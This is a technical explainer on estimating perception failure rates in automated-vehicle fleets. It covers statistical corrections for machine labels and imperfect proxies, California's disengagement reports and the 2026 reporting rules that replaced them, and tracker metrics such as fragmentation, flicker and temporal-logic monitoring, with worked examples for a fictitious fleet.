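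Software can also label recordings after the drive, using a larger network than the vehicle has time to run and frames from later in the recording. If a pedestrian becomes clearly visible at 20 metres, the software can trace her back through earlier frames and show that the vehicle should have detected her at 40 metres. This does not work for people the software never detects. If the developer trained the offline software on the same data as the vehicle's software, both may miss people in the same unusual clothing, and comparing their outputs will show no error. Tracing a person back can also produce positions for times when she was behind a van and no sensor could have detected her.

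Roadside sensors provide a different view. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026), a feasibility study, trains detectors at fixed locations without human labels, then uses their output as labels to train the software of passing vehicles. Combining these labels with labels from the vehicles' own data improved average precision, a common measure of detection quality, by about 10 points over either source alone, which suggests that the two sources make partly different errors. A developer who wanted to use the roadside labels to monitor a fleet, rather than for training as in the study, would first have to measure the roadside detectors' error rate.

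### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Offline software can label all 200,000 encounters in a day, while people can review perhaps 2,000. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. The developer calculates the error rate from the machine labels for all encounters, then uses the reviewed sample to estimate how far the machine labels are off, and subtracts the difference:

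corrected rate = machine rate (all) − [machine rate (sample) − human rate (sample)]

Suppose a vehicle fairly often places a pedestrian more than half a metre from her true position, and the offline software finds this error in 6.2 per cent of a day's encounters. In a random sample of 2,000 encounters from that day, the software finds 120 cases, or 6 per cent, while human reviewers find 100, or 5 per cent. The software overstates the rate in the sample by 1 percentage point, so the corrected rate for the day is 5.2 per cent.

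The 95 per cent confidence interval is the corrected rate plus or minus

1.96 × √(D/n + M/N)

where D is the variance of the difference between machine and human labels, M is the variance of the machine labels, and n and N are the numbers of reviewed and machine-labelled encounters. If the two kinds of label disagree in 40 of the 2,000 encounters, 30 of them flagged only by the software, the result is 5.2 per cent plus or minus 0.6 points. The human labels alone would give 5 per cent plus or minus 1 point, and achieving the same precision with them would take more than twice as many reviewed encounters.

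The correction requires no assumptions about how the software works, but in its basic form it requires both sets of encounters to come from the same distribution, so a sample from dry days in July cannot correct the labels for November. It also treats the human labels as true, and pedestrians whom both the software and the reviewers miss remain uncounted.

For rare failures, the same correction can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the machine label is a signal that flags half of all late tracks and 1 in 1,000 of the other encounters. With 2,000 human labels and no machine labels, the standard error (the typical deviation due to chance) is about 7 failures per 100,000 encounters, already far too large for a limit of 1 per 100,000. Adding the machine labels raises it to about 71. The reviewed sample contains about two false alarms on average, and chance variation in that number, say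 from none to four, changes the result far more than the late tracks do.

A variant called PPI++ gives the machine labels less weight if they correlate poorly with the human ones. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer has to estimate this correlation from the same small reviewed sample. It shows that, for normally distributed data, machine labels help only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.1 for 102 reviewed cases. Rare failures are far from normally distributed, but the fleet's signal would be of little use in any case. Its correlation with late tracks is about 0.05, so even an ideal weight would reduce the variance by only about 0.25 per cent.

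### Sensitivity and false alarms

Vehicles can often provide only indirect signals. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) suggest these proxies for missed pedestrians at a crosswalk: disagreement among several neural networks that process the same scene, and outside factors that affect perception, such as weather and time of day.

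Two numbers describe how well any such proxy works. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures in which it raises an alarm. Its false alarm rate, f, is the share of failure-free encounters in which it also raises one. If e is the true failure rate, the alarm rate is

a = s × e + f × (1 − e)

and solving for e gives

e = (a − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in terms of specificity, which is 1 − f. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the form used here, for software that grades the output of language models. If s equals f, the proxy raises alarms equally often with and without a failure, and the formula has no solution.

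Suppose the fictitious fleet uses a proxy with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. On a day with 2 late tracks, the proxy catches one on average. It also raises about 200 false alarms in the other encounters. The share of alarms that are real follows from a formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*:

(s × e) / (s × e + f × (1 − e))

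Here about 0.5 per cent of alarms, or one in 201, correspond to a late track. The proxy is still informative, since a late track is about 500 times as likely after an alarm as in an average encounter, but late tracks are so rare that nearly all alarms are false.

If the developer knows both properties of the proxy exactly, the correction works on average. Subtracting 200 false alarms from 201 alarms leaves 1, and dividing by 0.499 gives 2 failures a day. But if the false alarm rate is 1.01 in 1,000, 1 per cent higher than the developer believes, the fleet has 202 false alarms and 1 real alarm. The developer subtracts 200, attributes the remaining 3 to late tracks and calculates 6 failures a day, three times the permitted number. If the rate is 1 per cent lower than the developer believes, the result is minus 2 failures a day.

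To determine the false alarm rate to within about 1 per cent of its value, reviewers would need to find roughly 10,000 false alarms, which means reviewing 10 million encounters without a failure. The whole fleet takes 50 days to record that many, and reviewing them at one minute each would take more than 20,000 eight-hour shifts. Even then, the standard error of the corrected rate would be about 2 failures per 100,000 encounters, twice the limit in the safety case. The false alarm rate could also easily change by more than 1 per cent between a dry week and a wet one.

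The variance formula from Edwards and colleagues has separate terms for the number of alarms, the sensitivity and the false alarm rate. More driving reduces only the term for the number of alarms. The false alarm term depends on how many failure-free encounters people have checked.

Medical surveys have the same difficulty with much more common conditions. In a survey used by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test gave a false positive for 1 of 32 women without HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate from only those 32 women.

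An early COVID-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, relied at first on 371 known negative samples, 3 of which had tested positive. According to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), this was too few to distinguish true from false positives reliably, and the survey team raised the number to 3,324. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) analysed the survey with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent and a measured prevalence of 1.5 per cent, and still found that one of the two most plausible ranges for the true prevalence was near zero. In the fictitious fleet, false alarms outnumber real ones by 200 to 1.

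*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that negative estimates are common with this correction. It also criticises the usual practice of treating a test's accuracy as known when it is itself an estimate. A developer who replaced every negative result with zero and omitted the uncertainty would report perfect perception on many days without good reason.

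### Reviewing the alarms

The developer can avoid most of the trouble with false alarms by having people review every alarm. At one minute each, 201 alarms a day take less than three and a half hours to review. If the reviewers are accurate, only confirmed failures remain, the false alarm rate falls to zero, and the formula becomes the number of confirmed failures divided by the sensitivity. But the reviewers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1 false alarm in 100, they would add 2 false failures a day to the one real failure.

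Reviewing alarms does not reveal the proxy's sensitivity, because the failures it misses raise no alarm. In the fictitious fleet, only about 1 in 200,000 encounters without an alarm contains a late track, so a random sample of these encounters would probably contain too few late tracks to help. The developer could instead delete pedestrians from recorded object lists and count how often the proxy reacts. But artificial failures may be easier to catch than real ones. If the developer deletes a pedestrian halfway through an encounter, the pedestrian's track breaks off, which would not happen if the software had never detected her.

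Research on software that grades language models has clarified the trade-off between the two corrections. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found prediction-powered inference more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when people label a random sample of the same data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the Rogan–Gladen correction can in principle reuse a calibration from another system if the grader's error rates stay the same. Developers need this option for rare perception failures, because a random sample contains too few of them to measure sensitivity. The safety case then has to justify the assumption that a sensitivity measured on a test track or in last year's software still applies.

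The sensitivity must also refer to the same unit as the alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines an automated judge of conversations with transaction software, measured sensitivity for patterns of defects, but the formula required sensitivity for single conversation turns, so the paper treats its corrected rates as rough illustrations. A perception developer would make the same mistake by applying a sensitivity per frame to alarms per encounter. A proxy that catches a missed pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames might catch nearly every encounter that lasts 50 frames. It might also catch only 10 per cent of encounters, if it reacts to some pedestrians in every frame and to others in none.

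In the same study, the automated judge reported no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23. Correcting for sensitivity could not recover them, because zero divided by any sensitivity is still zero. The fleet's developer would have a similar problem if the proxy worked well in familiar conditions and poorly in new ones. With one confirmed failure a day, a sensitivity of 0.5 implies 2 late tracks a day, which the claim permits, but a sensitivity of 0.1 implies 10.

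## Disengagements and the reports that replaced them in California

A safety driver, the trained person behind the wheel of a test vehicle, watches the road independently of the vehicle's sensors and can react to a pedestrian the software never detected. A disengagement occurs when the driver takes over or the system gives up control, except at a planned stop. For more than a decade, California required companies to report their test vehicles' disengagements, and researchers used the reports to compare companies and study why automated driving failed. In April 2026, the state replaced these reports with reports on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

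### From a perception error to a takeover

Under California's old rule, a disengagement occurred when the technology detected its own failure or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing. Perception errors usually entered the count through the driver, because a system that misses a pedestrian has no fault to detect. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) found that drivers initiated 86 per cent of the 14,778 disengagements that companies reported for 2022 and 2023.

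*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a field test in Munich in which the vehicle lost track of a bus directly ahead. The bus was missing from the object list, so the vehicle accelerated toward it and a person had to stop the vehicle. The error led to a takeover only because it lasted long enough to change the vehicle's plan and someone noticed the change in time. Such an event counts as a perception failure only if the company also reports it and traces it to the perception software.

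Most perception errors do not lead to a disengagement. Suppose every vehicle in the fictitious fleet had a safety driver. Perception would establish a track too late about 730 times a year. If 5 per cent of these failures involved someone who was crossing, drivers would have a reason to take over about 36 times. If drivers also took over unnecessarily in 1 encounter in 10,000, they would add 7,300 takeovers a year. If the number of late tracks then doubled, the annual total would rise from about 7,340 to about 7,370, an increase smaller than the total's normal random variation.

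### What the California reports showed

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, analysed reports covering September 2014 to November 2016. Companies had driven 1,116,605 autonomous miles with 144 vehicles and reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The researchers converted the scanned reports into text, compiled a dictionary of phrases that indicate particular faults, and used it to match each description to a fault. They attributed 64 per cent of disengagements to machine learning (about 44 per cent to perception and 20 per cent to planning and control) and most of the rest to hardware problems and ordinary software faults.

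The perception category was broad, covering undetected construction zones and emergency vehicles as well as weather effects such as sun glare. The paper breaks down causes by company only for Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen, Waymo and Tesla, and Tesla's reports rarely allowed a classification. The other four companies reported 1,431 of the 5,328 disengagements, so the 64 per cent may not describe the rest. Even among these four, perception accounted for about half of the disengagements at Delphi, Nissan and Waymo but only 3 per cent at Volkswagen.

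The number of disengagements varied just as widely. Waymo drove 95 per cent of the miles and reported 9 per cent of the disengagements, while Bosch reported 2,067 in about 1,900 miles. Bosch and GM Cruise listed all of theirs as planned tests, but Banerjee and colleagues believed that only the tests were planned and the disengagements occurred naturally. Waymo had 18 disengagements per accident and Delphi had 572, though Delphi had only one accident. Because this ratio varied so much between companies, the raw count of disengagements was a poor leading indicator of accidents.

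The later reports were no easier to interpret. Khan and colleagues attributed 17 per cent of disengagements with a known cause to perception overall, with 21 per cent in 2022 and 12 per cent in 2023. The decline is weak evidence of better perception, because the mix of companies and roads also changed. Apple submitted 73 per cent of the reports in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023. The share of disengagements on streets rather than highways or freeways fell from about 60 to 24 per cent.

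Many reports also contained little detail about what had happened. The 14,778 reports for the two years contained only 542 distinct descriptions. Khan and colleagues also summarise an earlier study that excluded about 147,000 of 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 because two companies had described every driver takeover simply as "operator takeover".

Companies used their own definitions of a reportable event. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and disregarded cases in which nothing bad would have happened. This filter makes sense for estimating collisions, but it can remove cases in which perception missed a pedestrian who happened to stay out of the way. Anyone claiming that perception tracks objects in time has to count those cases too.

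### The Munich field test

A research team that examines its own takeovers can avoid some of these problems. Over four days in September 2025, Seegert and colleagues drove a converted Volkswagen van along a fixed suburban route of up to 9.9 km. The van used a modified version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, with a lidar-based object detector. In 26 rides, it covered 236 km in autonomous mode and had 30 disengagements, or about one every 8 km. The team counted every unplanned takeover that changed the van's steering or speed, including harmless ones when the van was stuck. An expert reviewed the recordings to determine each takeover's cause and severity.

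Perception caused 12 of the 30 disengagements. In eight of these, the software lost an object that was still there. The other four involved traffic lights, including three red lights that the software classified as green or off. Planning caused eight disengagements, six of them because vehicles blocked the lane and the software could not determine whether to pass them. Hardware caused three, and an error in the van's estimate of its own position caused one. In the remaining six, the safety driver was over-cautious and the system would probably have coped.

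Twelve perception events in 236 km give a rate of 0.051 per km. If the events occur independently, the 95 per cent interval for their expected number is about 6.2 to 21.0, or 0.026 to 0.089 per km. The upper limit is more than three times the lower one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the van passed the same junctions repeatedly within a few days and one awkward place could cause several events.

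The rate also depends on the route. The van passed 316 traffic lights, or 1.3 per km, and traffic-light errors led to four disengagements. The same software would have had none of these on a motorway without traffic lights, and about eight over the same distance in a district with twice as many lights per kilometre. A company can therefore report fewer disengagements by testing on easier roads, even if its perception does not improve.

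Driver caution has a similar effect. In five of the six unnecessary takeovers, the van had detected the object it was approaching, but the driver probably doubted that it had. Seegert and colleagues recommend giving safety drivers better information about the system's confidence. A display of detected objects might reduce takeovers without changing perception. It might also lead a driver to trust a wrong detection for too long.

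The study cannot show how many objects the van missed without a takeover, because the analysis starts from the takeovers. The team also excluded two rides on which it knew lidar object detection was not working. That is reasonable when assessing working software, but a fleet operator who did the same would remove some of its worst perception failures from the record.

### When the disengagement is the hazard

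A simple count gives every disengagement the same weight, although some are dangerous in themselves. In two of the hardware failures in Munich, the connection between the software and the vehicle broke while the van was steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road.

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in California. According to a report quoted in the California State Assembly briefing, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, found that the vehicle had crashed within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. A diagnostic function could treat a tiny rounding difference as a mismatch in the vehicle's location, and this false alarm caused the shutdown. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds.

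Nothing in this account suggests that perception missed the divider or the sign. Engineers would have looked for the fault in the wrong place if the developer had counted the shutdown as evidence of a perception failure, and they might have overlooked the danger if it had been counted as a successful detection of a system fault. The relevant safety performance indicator would be the share of shutdowns after which the vehicle reaches a safe state.

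A safety driver reduces this danger but needs time to respond. In the early California reports, drivers took an average of 0.85 seconds to take control after an alert, not counting the time before the alert. Banerjee and colleagues also found that drivers reacted more slowly as the miles driven increased, and they inferred that drivers become less alert as systems improve. The correlations were weak, at 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz. If the inference is right, drivers may also overlook more perception errors in a better system, and takeovers would fall faster than errors.

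### Why California ended the reports

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues California's permits for automated vehicles, adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists system failures, vehicle immobilisations and hard braking events as new safety metrics. Manufacturers have 120 days after the rules take effect to set up their processes for reporting these metrics.

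The California DMV writes in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. It agreed with manufacturers that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons that do not indicate a failure. It expects the new reports to focus on failures that matter for safety.

The record supports this criticism of the raw count. But the department says the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine ones, while the definition in the Assembly briefing covers only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety, so part of the problem was how companies applied the rule. California could have kept the reports and prescribed common categories for causes and severity. Khan and colleagues had proposed their list of causes as a template for this.

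Ending the disengagement reports did not affect vehicles already in commercial service, because the requirement applied only to vehicles driven under a testing permit, not to those under a deployment permit. A robotaxi without a safety driver would also have had nobody behind the wheel to notice a perception error.

### What companies now have to report

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or another vehicle system, that prevents the automated driving system from reliably performing its part of the driving task on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where the system's performance is degraded or inhibited. During testing, companies report such a failure only if the test driver takes over in response.

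Each report applies to different permits. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* covers vehicles that companies test with a driver and deployed Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under some conditions but need a person who can take over on request.

| Report | What counts | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction as defined above, to which a person responds by taking over | Testing with a driver, and deployment at Level 3 |
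| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane on a public road and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and driverless deployment |
| Braking event | In autonomous mode, on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h), the vehicle loses at least 3 m/s (11 km/h) by braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds | Testing with or without a driver, but not deployment |

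The braking thresholds apply jointly. A vehicle that brakes at just over 5 m/s² for half a second loses only about 2.5 m/s, so it has to brake harder or for at least 0.6 seconds for the event to count. The DMV limited the rule to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. It also wanted to avoid reports of harmless manoeuvres that might mislead the public.

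### What the new reports can say about perception

Whether a missed pedestrian counts as a system failure depends on the meaning of "malfunction". ISO 21448 treats such a miss as a functional insufficiency if every component works as designed. Khan and colleagues cite a study of the 2021 California reports that attributed 69 per cent of disengagements to insufficiencies and 14 per cent to faults. If companies interpret "malfunction" narrowly, the reports will omit most perception failures. In the Munich test, only the three hardware failures and the positioning error would clearly qualify. The term could be read more broadly, since the DMV includes degraded performance and defines the driving task to include detecting and classifying objects. Even then, a single missed pedestrian might not prevent the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis".

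The reporting form has nine cause codes, including software, hardware, weather and the actions of other road users, but none for perception. A company that reported a missed pedestrian could enter "software issue", the same code as for a crashed navigation program. The DMV also asks for a plain-language description, and how useful the report is for assessing perception will depend largely on that description.

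Immobilisations provide information about vehicles that operate without a safety driver, including those in commercial service. A vehicle may stop because it detects an obstacle that is not there, or because it cannot classify something in its path. It may also stop for reasons unrelated to perception errors. The Assembly briefing mentions a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that switched off traffic lights and stopped Waymo vehicles, and activists who placed traffic cones on the bonnets of automated vehicles in 2023. The required details listed in the briefing include how long the vehicle stopped and whether it blocked emergency services, but not why it stopped.

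The definition also excludes some stops that perception errors do cause. For example, a vehicle may stop for a phantom obstacle, then continue by itself after a remote assistant, who can advise the system but not drive, confirms that the road is clear. This does not count as an immobilisation. Nor does a missed pedestrian normally lead to one, because the vehicle does not usually stop. A developer could reduce immobilisations by making the software ignore more of its uncertain detections, but it would then miss more objects.

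Hard braking is more closely related to perception errors. A vehicle can brake suddenly for a phantom object or for a real one that the software detects too late. At 56 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle must brake at more than 5 m/s² to stop for a stationary obstacle first detected less than about 29 metres away. If the software detects the obstacle at 35 metres, about 4 m/s² is enough and the event remains below the threshold, even if the software should have detected the obstacle much earlier.

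Phantom objects can also cause long, gentle braking. The phantom car in the study by Kaul and colleagues would have slowed the vehicle by 7.2 m/s over 19 seconds, an average deceleration of only about 0.4 m/s². Conversely, a vehicle with perfect perception has to brake hard if a child runs out from behind a van. If perception misses the child completely, the vehicle does not brake, and the event appears in the reports only if a collision follows or the company treats a driver's takeover as a response to a system failure.

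Companies must report what type of object the automated driving system recognised as the reason for braking. This entry comes from the same perception software that may have made an error. If the software mistook a shadow for a car, the company would report a car. The California DMV originally planned to require a full description of the causes of each event, but dropped that requirement because it would have involved laborious manual review.

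Repeated reports from the same place may still reveal phantom braking. The reports give latitude and longitude to four decimal places, or about 11 metres. If several vehicles brake for a "car" under the same bridge, where other traffic flows freely, the DMV has good reason to request the recordings. Complaints about hard braking have led to corrections before. NHTSA investigated Cruise after its robotaxis braked inappropriately and were hit from behind, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

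The speed limit of 35 mph and the exclusion of deployed vehicles make these reports less useful for a fleet like the fictitious one. Many of its encounters with pedestrians would take place on slower streets, and after launch it would not have to report braking events at all. Its developer can still record these events everywhere and have people sort them into phantom objects, late detections and justified emergency stops, which the official form does not distinguish.

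### Takeovers as material for investigation

Developers can also continue to record disengagements. The numbers are hard to compare between companies or software versions, but engineers can learn from individual takeovers what to repair. In Munich, the van passed almost 99 per cent of traffic lights without a disengagement, and Seegert and colleagues estimate that the software misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of frames. That error rate would be respectable on a dataset, but on the road a few wrong frames in succession were enough to make the van treat a red light as green.

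Takeovers also tend to draw attention to the errors that matter most. In the fictitious fleet, safety drivers would respond to only about 5 per cent of late tracks, those involving people who are crossing. Reviewing every takeover, about 20 a day at one minute each, would take 20 minutes a day and could uncover about 36 dangerous failures a year. A random sample of 20 encounters a day would contain a late track of any kind only about once in 14 years.

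For each takeover, the developer needs the sensor data and object lists from before the event, so that engineers can check whether a track existed and when it began. Engineers also need to judge what would have happened without the takeover. Seegert and colleagues distinguish critical safety failures, precautionary takeovers during a temporary malfunction, traffic violations, stuck vehicles, and unnecessary takeovers. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and suggest adding objective measures, such as the time remaining before a collision, and short comments from the driver. A driver might explain that a pedestrian looked about to step into the road, which would be hard to infer from the recordings.

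Developers get fewer such cases when they remove safety drivers. If the developer of the fictitious fleet kept drivers in 50 of its 1,000 vehicles, those drivers would encounter only about two of the dangerous late tracks a year.

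## Broken tracks, identity switches and flicker

Even without a safety driver, a vehicle produces an object list several times a second, and the list can contain signs of error. A pedestrian may vanish for a few frames and return, or change into a cyclist and back. Vehicles can record these events in every encounter without ground truth. The events can also be dangerous. In the Munich field test by Seegert and colleagues, eight of the 30 disengagements began when the software lost an object that was still there. It is harder to establish how well their frequency measures perception error.

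### How a tracker loses a pedestrian

Suppose a tracker runs ten times a second and follows a pedestrian who is 3 metres to the right of the vehicle's path and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. For each frame, a typical tracker goes through these steps:

1. Predict: it moves every track forward by a tenth of a second, so the pedestrian should now be 2.85 metres from the path.
2. Match: it pairs new detections with predicted positions so that the total distance is as small as possible, and rejects pairs that are too far apart. A detection at 2.95 metres is close enough.
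3. Update: it moves the track part of the way towards the detection, for example to 2.89 metres. A Kalman filter, a common method for this step, gives the detection more weight when the prediction is uncertain.
4. Create: a detection that matches no track starts a provisional one, which enters the object list after, say, three consecutive detections.
5. Delete: a track without detections continues on prediction alone for, say, four frames, and the tracker removes it at the fifth.

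An established track easily survives a single missed detection, because the prediction bridges the gap. A provisional track is more fragile if one miss resets the count. When the detector finds the pedestrian in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the average number of frames until three consecutive detections is

(1 − p³) / (p³ × (1 − p))

At a detection probability of 0.9, this is about 3.7 frames, and at 0.5 it is 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres in that time. Unstable detection can therefore cause the late tracks that the fictitious fleet's safety case limits.

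If the detector misses an already tracked pedestrian for five frames, the tracker deletes the track. The pedestrian returns to the list only after three new detections, on a new track with no history. This break, called fragmentation, can also result from a class change, because some trackers match only detections of the same class. When the detector starts to label the pedestrian as a cyclist, the old track receives no more detections and expires while a new one begins.

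An identity switch can happen when two people pass each other and the detector misses one of them when they are closest. The tracker may attach the remaining detection to the wrong track, which then follows a different person and briefly has the wrong speed and direction. Flicker often occurs when a confidence score moves just above and below the detector's minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, a pedestrian who scores 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 in consecutive frames disappears in the second frame.

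### Benchmark scores need the true identities

Researchers compare trackers on labelled recordings. A widely used set of measures called CLEAR MOT includes multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) / true objects

Each count is a total over all frames, so a pedestrian present for 100 frames counts as 100 true objects. CLEAR MOT also reports the number of identity switches separately, which is useful because a single switch hardly changes MOTA. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in frames 50 and 51, and the tracker then gives her a new identity number. MOTA is 1 − (2 + 0 + 1)/100, or 0.97. If she had kept her number, it would be 0.98.

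Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) gives identity more weight. It is the square root of detection accuracy times association accuracy, averaged over a range of matching tolerances. Detection accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false positives, which gives 0.98 here. For association accuracy, the evaluator divides, for each correct detection, the number of frames in which its track follows the person by the number in which either is present. Each of the pedestrian's two tracks covers 49 of her 100 frames, which gives 0.49. If all the reported positions are exact, HOTA is √(0.98 × 0.49), or about 0.69. It would be 0.98 if the track number had not changed.

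Other measures describe continuity more directly. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects with cameras that record changes in brightness, reports the average length of uninterrupted detection and the longest interruption, each as a share of the time the object was present. The pedestrian would score 0.49 on the first measure and 0.02 on the second.

None of these scores can be computed on the road, because the vehicle has no ground truth for which objects were present or which was which. They are also incomplete measures of safety. Kaul and colleagues point out that MOTA and HOTA treat all errors equally, so missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane counts as much as missing one 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

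### Counts that vehicles can make themselves

A vehicle can count events that resemble these errors by comparing its object lists from different times. The distances and times in the table were chosen for the fictitious fleet.

| Indicator | What the vehicle counts | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks per track-hour | A track ends within sensor range, and a new one starts within 1 second and 1 metre of where the old one should be. The developer divides the total by the combined duration of all tracks | A pedestrian walks behind a tree |
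| Class changes per track | The class differs from that in the previous frame | A cyclist dismounts |
| Close-range appearances per 1,000 tracks | A track starts less than 40 metres ahead, although nothing blocked the view of that spot | A passenger steps out of a parked car |
| Bridged gaps per track-hour, with their lengths | A track continues on prediction alone for one or more frames | A passing van hides the pedestrian |

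If an average pedestrian track in the fictitious fleet lasts 9 seconds, its 200,000 daily encounters add up to 500 track-hours. The limit of 40 broken tracks a day is therefore 0.08 breaks per track-hour. Dividing by duration makes slow and fast streets comparable, since longer tracks have more opportunities to break. But the track-hours also include phantom objects. A post that the software steadily tracks as a pedestrian adds hours without breaks and makes the rate look better.

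Close-range appearances are the most direct sign of a late track, because a pedestrian first detected at 15 metres first appears on the list at 15 metres. The count still depends on the vehicle's own estimate of whether anything blocked its view.

A vehicle cannot reliably count identity switches. It can look for tracks whose speed, size or direction changes more abruptly than a person's could, but two people of similar build walking at the same pace may swap tracks without such a jump.

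### A flicker rule on ten frames

An object's state is its class, or "missing" if the detector doesn't find it. The developer has to decide how quickly this state must change twice to count as flicker. The following rule allows three frames, or 0.3 seconds.

1. Compare the object's state in this frame with its state in the previous frame. If they are the same, go to the next frame.
2. If they differ and the stored change is at most three frames old, record one flicker and clear the stored change.
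3. If they differ and there is no such recent change, store this frame's number.

In the example, P stands for pedestrian, C for cyclist and a dash for missing.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | P | P | – | P | P | P | P | C | C | P |
| Changed | | | yes | yes | | | | yes | | yes |
| Stored change | | | 3 | cleared | | | | 8 | | cleared |
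| Flicker | | | | yes | | | | | | yes |

The rule records two flickers, one in presence and one in class. If the developer allowed only one frame between changes, the rule would miss the class flicker. A lasting change from pedestrian to cyclist would not count as flicker under either setting, but it would add to the number of class changes per track.

The result also depends on how often the vehicle saves its output. If it saved only every fifth frame, the record would contain frames 1 and 6, both with a pedestrian, and would not show any failure in between. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) did not apply the flicker rule from *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* to the nuScenes driving dataset because they found its sampling rate of two frames a second too low.

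### Rules written in temporal logic

Computer scientists use temporal logic to specify how a system should behave over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". These logics usually describe a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle, but the number of objects on a street changes. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) adds "for every object in this frame" and "there is an object in this frame", and it can refer back to an earlier frame.

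Skysong Innovations, a technology-licensing organisation, gives an example of a rule that TQTL can express. If the software labels a cyclist with a probability above 70 per cent, the probability must not fall below 60 per cent in the next five frames. A monitor can also calculate how far the output is from breaking such a rule, or by how much it has broken it. If the lowest probability is 65 per cent, the rule holds with a margin of 5 percentage points, and at 40 per cent the software violates it by 20. A developer could follow this margin over time and notice it shrinking before violations become frequent.

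Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent text on TQTL, includes a more tolerant version that allows the cyclist to disappear if the software reports a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the same place with a probability above 60 per cent. This avoids an alarm when someone gets off a bicycle, but it also misses cases where the software mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian. A developer should therefore use it only if the planner handles both classes equally well.

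The patent text assumes that every object keeps one identity number throughout the recording. On the road, the tracker assigns that number, and it may change at the moment the developer wants to examine. If cyclist 17 disappears and returns as cyclist 23, a rule about cyclist 17 cannot establish that they are the same person.

Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues (2019) showed in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* that TQTL rules can provide useful information about two detection networks without ground-truth labels. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built a tool that checks such rules while the perception software runs. One of its rules requires any object with a confidence above 0.8 to have existed in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. The rule exempts objects near the edge of the image because they may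 be entering or leaving the camera's view, but as written it would also raise an alarm for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image. A second rule requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 per cent.

The PerceMon team tested both rules in a driving simulator, with a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset and a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crossing. With ten objects in view, checking a frame took about half a millisecond. That is fast enough for a vehicle, but the experiment did not measure how often a violation coincided with a real error. More elaborate rules can take much longer to check. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which adds spatial relations to TQTL, describes the main design problem as balancing what a language can express against what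 a computer can check.

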